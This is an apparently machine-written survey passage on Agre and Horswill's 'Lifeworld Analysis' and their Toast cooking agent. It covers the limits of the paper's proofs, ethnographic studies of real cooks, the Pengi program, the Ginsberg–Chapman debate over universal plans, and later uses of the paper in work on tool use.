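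Agre and Horswill's main conclusion is that their many versions of Toast share one underlying structure. Each version binds real objects to the parts in a simple task, washes dirty tools or picks clean ones, and looks up the next action in a table. The versions differ in the conventions they use to keep track of the bindings, so a designer could switch from the state convention to the place convention without rewriting the table. Agre and Horswill describe the versions only briefly, so readers have to trust that the actual programs fit this account.

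### Shared pans and hot burners

Lemma 7 covers two dishes only if they share no objects. The published run doesn't meet this condition, since Toast used one spatula for the omelette and both pancakes. Sharing a spatula does little harm, because the cook can wash it without disturbing any food. However, a proof that covers this case would have to combine Lemma 7 with the argument about tools.

A shared pan is a bigger problem, because if the omelette is in the only pan when the pancake's turn comes, the cook can't empty the pan without spoiling the omelette. Waiting may be enough. But even if the cook divides the turns fairly, two dishes can deadlock over the only pan and the only bowl, when each dish is using one and needs the other.

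The other difficulty is that a fair interleaving may spend a thousand steps on the toast before it returns to the pancake. This delay is harmless under the assumptions of Lemma 7, where nothing changes unless the cook changes it, but Toast's burners keep heating and can burn a cooked pancake. A proof that nothing burns would have to compare the longest time a dish might wait with the time the burner takes to ruin it, and Agre and Horswill don't attempt such a proof. Even their own example of a good interleaving, making toast while the egg cooks, depends on a burner that keeps heating while the cook does something else.

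### Cooks in real kitchens

David de Léon (2003), in *Actions, Artefacts and Cognition*, described how ten people cooked in their own kitchens. He filmed each person once, for about an hour, while they made an ordinary lunch or dinner and thought aloud. He then interviewed them and looked through their cupboards. He was looking for more habits of the kind that Kirsh had described, so his films can show that such habits exist, but not how common they are. He didn't design the study to test Agre and Horswill's paper, which he doesn't cite.

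Some of the habits closely resemble Toast's conventions. Marcus (the names are pseudonyms) rinsed eight mushrooms and put each one back upside down, so he could see at a glance which were done. De Léon points out that mushrooms are also easier to quarter upside down, so helping his memory may not have been his only reason. Benny kept salt and sugar in identical tins and told them apart by where they stood.

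Marcus also set out most of his ingredients before he began, which he said gave him an overview of the order in which to do things. He included a leek and two peppers that he had bought for another meal, and he had to check the recipe before he put them back in the fridge. One would expect this mistake from someone who treats everything on the counter as in use.

Belinda looked at her watch and worked out that her rice needed another quarter of an hour. She then checked the rice three times, about five minutes apart, and didn't use the watch again. Like Toast, she chose what to do next based on the state of the food.

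But the cooks also looked ahead. Belinda fried her meat first because she thought she could do the rest while the rice cooked, and Benny started the chicken before the rice because rice doesn't take long. Toast's algorithm never compares how long two jobs will take, and a cook can't see how long food will take by looking at it raw. De Léon calls what the cooks did planning in the broadest sense, because they settled the order of a few large jobs and improvised the details.

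They also had the two problems that Lemma 7 leaves out. Robert put spices into hot oil before he had chopped the onion, and then had to chop fast because the spices were starting to smoke. Marcus had two pots that needed the one hot plate that worked well, so he waited until the potatoes were soft, moved them off and put the peas on. John's potatoes were nearly done long before the rest of the meal, so he turned off the heat and left them in the hot water. This made the proofs' assumption that a cook can leave food alone roughly true, though potatoes keep softening in hot water.

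Agre and Horswill acknowledged that their analysis doesn't cover improvisation, such as when Lisa had to use a measuring cup in a way that no table of its customary uses would have included. She needed 120 grams of coconut flakes and had no scales, only the cup, which was marked for rice, sugar and porridge oats. She decided that coconut probably weighed about the same as oats, used the oat markings, and checked the result against how much was left in the 200-gram bag.

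Josh Tenenberg, who once cooked professionally, recorded himself making a grilled cheese sandwich. In *An ethnography of reason* (2025), he wrote that he didn't need to keep a detailed mental account of his progress, because he could see it from the bread, the pan and the flame. He thought he could have taken a phone call and then seen at once what to do next. He wrote the account to argue against treating minds as computers, so he isn't a neutral witness. He also reported looking ahead. When he saw thick cheese on dense bread, he imagined the bread burning before the cheese melted, so he covered the pan with a lid, though the bread still burnt slightly.

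A sandwich shows its state better than most dishes do. In *Cook's Collage*, Tran, Calcaterra and Mynatt, who designed a kitchen display for home cooks, report that people making several recipes at once sometimes forget which ingredients they have added and how many scoops they have counted. Toast avoids this problem because each new ingredient changes the state of its simulated batter. A real cook can't see whether the flour in a bowl already has baking powder in it, and would need a further convention to keep track, such as moving each packet to the other side of the bowl after using it.

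## How does the paper relate to situated AI, and how was it received?

Agre and Horswill had introduced Toast before "Lifeworld Analysis", in the 1992 conference paper *Cultural Support for Improvisation*. Agre (1995) then used the program as the case study in *Computational Research on Interaction and Agency*, a survey of research on how agents deal with their surroundings. He wrote that Toast could choose its actions with an extremely simple mechanism because its designers had discovered useful structures in its world. An earlier program, Pengi, had much less structure to work with because it played a video game.

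### Pengi and the trouble with plans

In his 1988 thesis, Agre traced AI's idea of planning to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, a 1960 book by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. They defined a plan as any hierarchical process that controls the order of an organism's operations, and compared it to a computer program. But they also used the word for a rough sketch of what to do. Agre complained that using the word so broadly let people call anything planning. He thought that people mostly improvise, meaning that they continually redecide what to do, and that a plan is only one of the things they may consult.

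In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) compared two ways of using a plan. An agent can execute it mechanically, as a computer runs a program, or interpret it, as people interpret instructions from someone else. Suppose the plan is to fetch a pen from the kitchen. If the kitchen door is closed, a mechanical agent at least discovers that it needs a new plan. If there is a pen on a desk just outside the kitchen, the agent walks past it because nothing has gone wrong to prompt a new plan.

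Chapman wrote Pengi, with some help from Agre. It controls a penguin in the game Pengo, in which the penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. The cubes slide in straight lines, so the penguin needs a cube in the same row or column as the bee. If there isn't one, the penguin may be able to kick a cube sideways so that it stops against another cube, in line with the bee. It can then walk round and kick the cube again. A conventional planner would store these steps and keep checking that they still applied, whereas Pengi follows no stored plan and reasons through its situation afresh at every moment. That reasoning can include ideas about what might happen next, and Agre and Chapman complained that another researcher had read them as denying this.

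Agre later had doubts about Pengi. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) explained that the program had an overhead view of its world and no body, so anything on the screen could matter at any time. The game was also hostile and partly random, so few stable arrangements helped the program keep track of things. It could track a particular bee only by following it across the screen. He concluded that Pengi had not been the clear alternative to conventional AI that he and Chapman had hoped for.

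Toast's kitchen has the stability that Pengi's game lacked. This makes Toast a better illustration of Agre's ideas about routine activity, but also an easier case.

### Could a table ever be big enough?

Matthew Ginsberg published the best-defined objection to this kind of agent in *Universal Planning* (1989). His main target was Marcel Schoppers, who had proposed "universal plans" that give an agent an action for every possible situation, but he also counted Pengi as an approximate universal plan. Ginsberg defined a universal plan as a function from situations to actions, which "Lifeworld Analysis" calls a policy, so his objection matters for Toast too.

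Ginsberg argued that most universal plans need enormous circuits because there are far more plans than small circuits. An agent with n yes-or-no sensors can face 2ⁿ situations, if every combination of readings is possible. Even if the agent only has to decide whether to act, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different universal plans. But there are at most 16ᵍ(g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹ circuits with g logic gates, which is a much smaller number unless g is enormous. By this formula, most plans for 20 sensors need roughly 31,000 gates or more, and most plans for 40 sensors need about 15 billion.

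Ginsberg gave the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a task with more than 9! = 362,880 possible situations. Nils Nilsson had built a universal plan for this task, but he had given it special sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first. Ginsberg found it hardly surprising that the plan worked with these sensors.

Ginsberg's other example came from Schoppers, who had used the story of a baby who keeps disturbing someone's blocks to show why an agent should have its reactions ready. Ginsberg replied that if the baby kept moving his first block, he would try something new. He might carry both blocks together or lock the baby in the bathroom, depending on whose baby it was. He accepted that ready-made responses were reasonable for walking or playing a video game, but for cognitive tasks he wanted an agent that could do better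 by thinking longer. Toast can't do this, because extra time doesn't change what it finds in its table.

Chapman (1989) answered Ginsberg in the same issue of *AI Magazine*, in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. He pointed out that Ginsberg's proof concerned arbitrary functions and would apply equally to any other computation. The same argument would rule out vision, for example, because computing an arbitrary function of an image needs a circuit whose size grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that allows much smaller circuits. Chapman added that Pengi's visual system keeps some information from one moment to the next, so Pengi doesn't always act the same way on the same sensor readings.

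To show this, he spent a day writing a program called Blockhead, which copies a tower of lettered blocks. He ran it on a problem with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and its decision-making circuit had only 152 gates. Blockhead uses a few visual markers, which work like fingers placed on a picture:

- It puts one marker on the block it has to copy and another on a spare block with the same letter.
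- It moves a third marker up to the top of whatever is piled on the spare block.
- It puts the top block of the pile on the table, and repeats this until the spare block is clear.
- It adds the spare block to the new tower and moves the first marker up to the next letter.

Blockhead never has to identify the blocks in the pile, because they all go on the table. It therefore treats an enormous number of arrangements as the same.

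Chapman was right about the counting argument. It shows that most functions need huge circuits, but designers don't need most functions. Blockhead is weaker evidence about what such agents can do in general, because Chapman chose a task with a simple repetitive solution and let the visual system read the blocks directly from the simulator's data. He also accepted that Pengi was specific to one game, didn't improve with practice and couldn't recognize some new situations. He didn't answer the example of the baby, which is about inventing a new response, not the size of a table.

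In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg distinguished plans that cover every situation from stored reactions that cover only some situations and mainly save the results of earlier planning. Schoppers's *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) defended his universal plans as a way to get faster responses by using more storage space.

Chapman agreed that many tasks require people to make and use plans. In a 1986 paper, reprinted on Chapman's website Meaningness, he and Agre had suggested how an agent without a separate planner might come to do this. In one of their examples, someone vacuums a dining room by moving a piece of furniture, vacuuming and then moving the next piece. Once people notice this pattern in their own behaviour, they may think to move all the furniture first. Agre and Chapman called this internalization, which Toast can't do, and admitted that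 they didn't know how it happened in general.

### Are these programs symbolic after all?

Vera and Simon, who had called situated AI a collection of related views, also objected in the same 1993 article that the movement's programs were symbolic systems after all. They counted any pattern that stands for something as a symbol. By this definition Pengi used symbols, because it had an internal signal for "the-bee-I-am-chasing", which stands for whichever bee the penguin is chasing. Agre replied in the same journal with an article called *The Symbolic Worldview*.

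In his 1997 chapter, Agre recalled that when somebody wrote a program with new ideas in mind, colleagues would say they could equally well describe it as having knowledge and executing plans, and would conclude that it was nothing new. He thought AI researchers had come to use terms such as "plan" and "model" so loosely that the words could cover any alternative. But he granted that his programs were incremental advances on a technical level.

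Toast is also symbolic by Vera and Simon's definition, since the entry "broken" in its table stands for the state of an egg. But whether or not the entry is a symbol, the proofs show that the cook doesn't need a stored record of which egg is in use, as long as the conventions hold. The definition therefore doesn't determine how much an agent has to remember, which is the question "Lifeworld Analysis" addresses.

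### What the proofs added

Agre and Horswill did not favor either planning or reaction in advance, and they intended their methods to be equally useful for designing any type of machinery. Agre's thesis had already recommended looking for the simplest machinery that fits an activity. "Lifeworld Analysis" added a way to prove that given simple machinery is enough.

"Lifeworld Analysis" makes Chapman's answer to Ginsberg more exact. Chapman had said that tasks have structure, and had written a program that exploited some of it. Agre and Horswill described particular structures, such as tools that the cook can reset without disturbing anything else, and used proofs to show how each one simplifies the cook's decisions. Their definitions also specify when these simplifications apply.

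Ginsberg's worry about convenient sensors still applies despite the proofs. Toast's simulator reports whether an egg is beaten, much as Nilsson's sensors reported how much of "fruitcake" was finished. Conventions can show a real cook which eggs are in use, but a robot would still need a way to recognise a beaten egg.

Agre and Horswill explain a lifeworld as the simplified environment that the agent deals with, the projection that simplifies it, and the conventions that make this projection possible. Two cooks with the same eggs and pans can therefore have different lifeworlds if only one puts idle eggs away. The paper's mathematics has no separate symbol for a lifeworld.

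Other researchers were also classifying environments by what an agent needs in them. Agre and Horswill cite Michael Littman, who in 1993 measured by experiment how much memory and looking ahead a learning program needed to learn the best policy for an environment. Agre and Horswill instead derived what the agent needs from the properties of the objects. Their method explains why a simple agent succeeds, but it applies only to environments that fit their definitions, and it leaves out deadlines and shared pans, as the cooks in de Léon's films showed.

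### Changing the environment to suit the agent

In *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*, David Kirsh studies the closely related question of how creatures benefit from changing their surroundings. He begins by observing that a body which is very fast on flat ground is unlikely to be equally agile on rocks, but that a creature that can make a path through the rocks gets more use out of the body it has.

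Kirsh represents a task as a graph whose points are states and whose links are actions, and measures each step by time, energy or reliability. A creature can change the graph. It can avoid difficult starting points, as a beaver does when it skips a stream that would be hard to dam, or it can prevent them through routine maintenance. It can also leave the graph unchanged and reduce the mental work of finding a way through it, which Kirsh calls making the task more cognitively congenial.

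Both kinds of change occur in Toast's kitchen. If the cook washes the only whisk every evening, breakfast can start in five possible states instead of ten. Keeping the eggs in use on the counter saves the cook from remembering which eggs they are, though it doesn't remove any cooking steps.

Kirsh's costs can show that one arrangement is better than another, whereas Agre and Horswill's proofs show only that the cook will finish. Kirsh also warns that a change may help with one task and harm another. For example, if chimpanzees leave a good nutcracking stone where they will need it again, they save a search, but the stone may attract predators. However, he doesn't prove that a particular simple mechanism can carry out a task.

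Kristian Hammond, Timothy Converse and Joshua Grass called another part of this work "stabilization". Agre and Horswill use the term for habits such as restocking the pantry, or leaving something by the door as soon as one realises one must take it to work. The proofs about Toast assume the results of such habits, since they start with eggs already in the kitchen and include no shopping. Kirsh's graph can show how much a full refrigerator helps the cook, and stabilization keeps it full from week to week.

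### Agre's verdict and later uses of the paper

Agre had once hoped to replace the foundations of AI, but by 1997 he no longer believed in that kind of revolution. He recalled colleagues telling him to prove his ideas by writing programs that solved problems better than anyone else's. He thought this was the wrong test, because it forced him to express his disagreement with the field in the field's own terms. He recommended a "critical technical practice", in which people who build systems also examine the assumptions behind them and treat some technical failures as signs of deeper confusion. He had left computing for social science, feeling that he had said everything he could through programs.

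Agre reported that other researchers had cited the original Pengi paper extensively, but he attributed part of its success to timing, as it had appeared just when American military planners were becoming interested in autonomous battlefield robots. He also thought that research on agents interacting with their surroundings had become reasonably well established as one approach within AI. "Lifeworld Analysis" suits this more modest aim, since it makes its case with state machines and lemmas that a planning researcher could accept.

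St. Amant's *The Use of Tools* (2001), a technical note from North Carolina State University, lists fourteen characteristics of tools and tool use. It credits Agre and Horswill's "Lifeworld Analysis" with the criterion that tools are reusable. By that criterion, a hammer is a tool but construction materials aren't. This is looser than the definition in the paper's proofs, which excludes a bowl while it has batter in it, even though the bowl is reusable.

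St. Amant also wrote that there seemed to be no strong candidates for a formal representation of tool use, even though he cited "Lifeworld Analysis", which formally defines a tool. This is probably because he wanted software agents and robots to learn to use tools, so he needed to represent facts such as how much room a hammer needs to swing. Agre and Horswill's definition covers only how using or resetting a tool affects the rest of a task.

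*Tool Use for Autonomous Agents* (2005), from the same university, names "Lifeworld Analysis" among AI's accounts of tool use but finds the most extensive analyses in other fields, particularly the study of animal cognition. It proposes testing an agent's intelligence by giving it problems that require tools, beginning with tasks such as using a pole to reach an object. Toast would fail that task unless its programmers had already listed that use of the pole. But the 2005 paper also imagines a rescue robot that splashes paint on each area it has searched so that it can see what remains, which is the same technique as Toast's conventions for eggs. Neither of these works discusses the proofs.

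Neemeh (2019), in *Cultural Affordances in AI Perception*, doesn't cite Agre and Horswill but returns to their disagreement with Gibson about culture. Gibson had written that, for someone who lives in a community with a postal system, a postbox affords posting a letter. Neemeh objects that a robot could learn little about the postal system from the box's shape or colour. Some designers supply such knowledge as explicit rules. Neemeh accepts that a rule is the efficient way to represent a building's closing time, but thinks habit is enough for many other customs. In one experiment, a person taught a robot to open a drawer by guiding its hand. On Neemeh's interpretation, the robot also learned to open it gently, without a rule against yanking it, because the teacher had demonstrated only acceptable ways.

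Training of this kind lets a robot benefit from customs that nobody has analysed. But its success doesn't show whether simpler machinery would have been enough, or which features of the drawer and the room the habit depends on. To learn when the habit would fail, a designer would still have to study the robot's surroundings, as Agre and Horswill did with Toast's kitchen.
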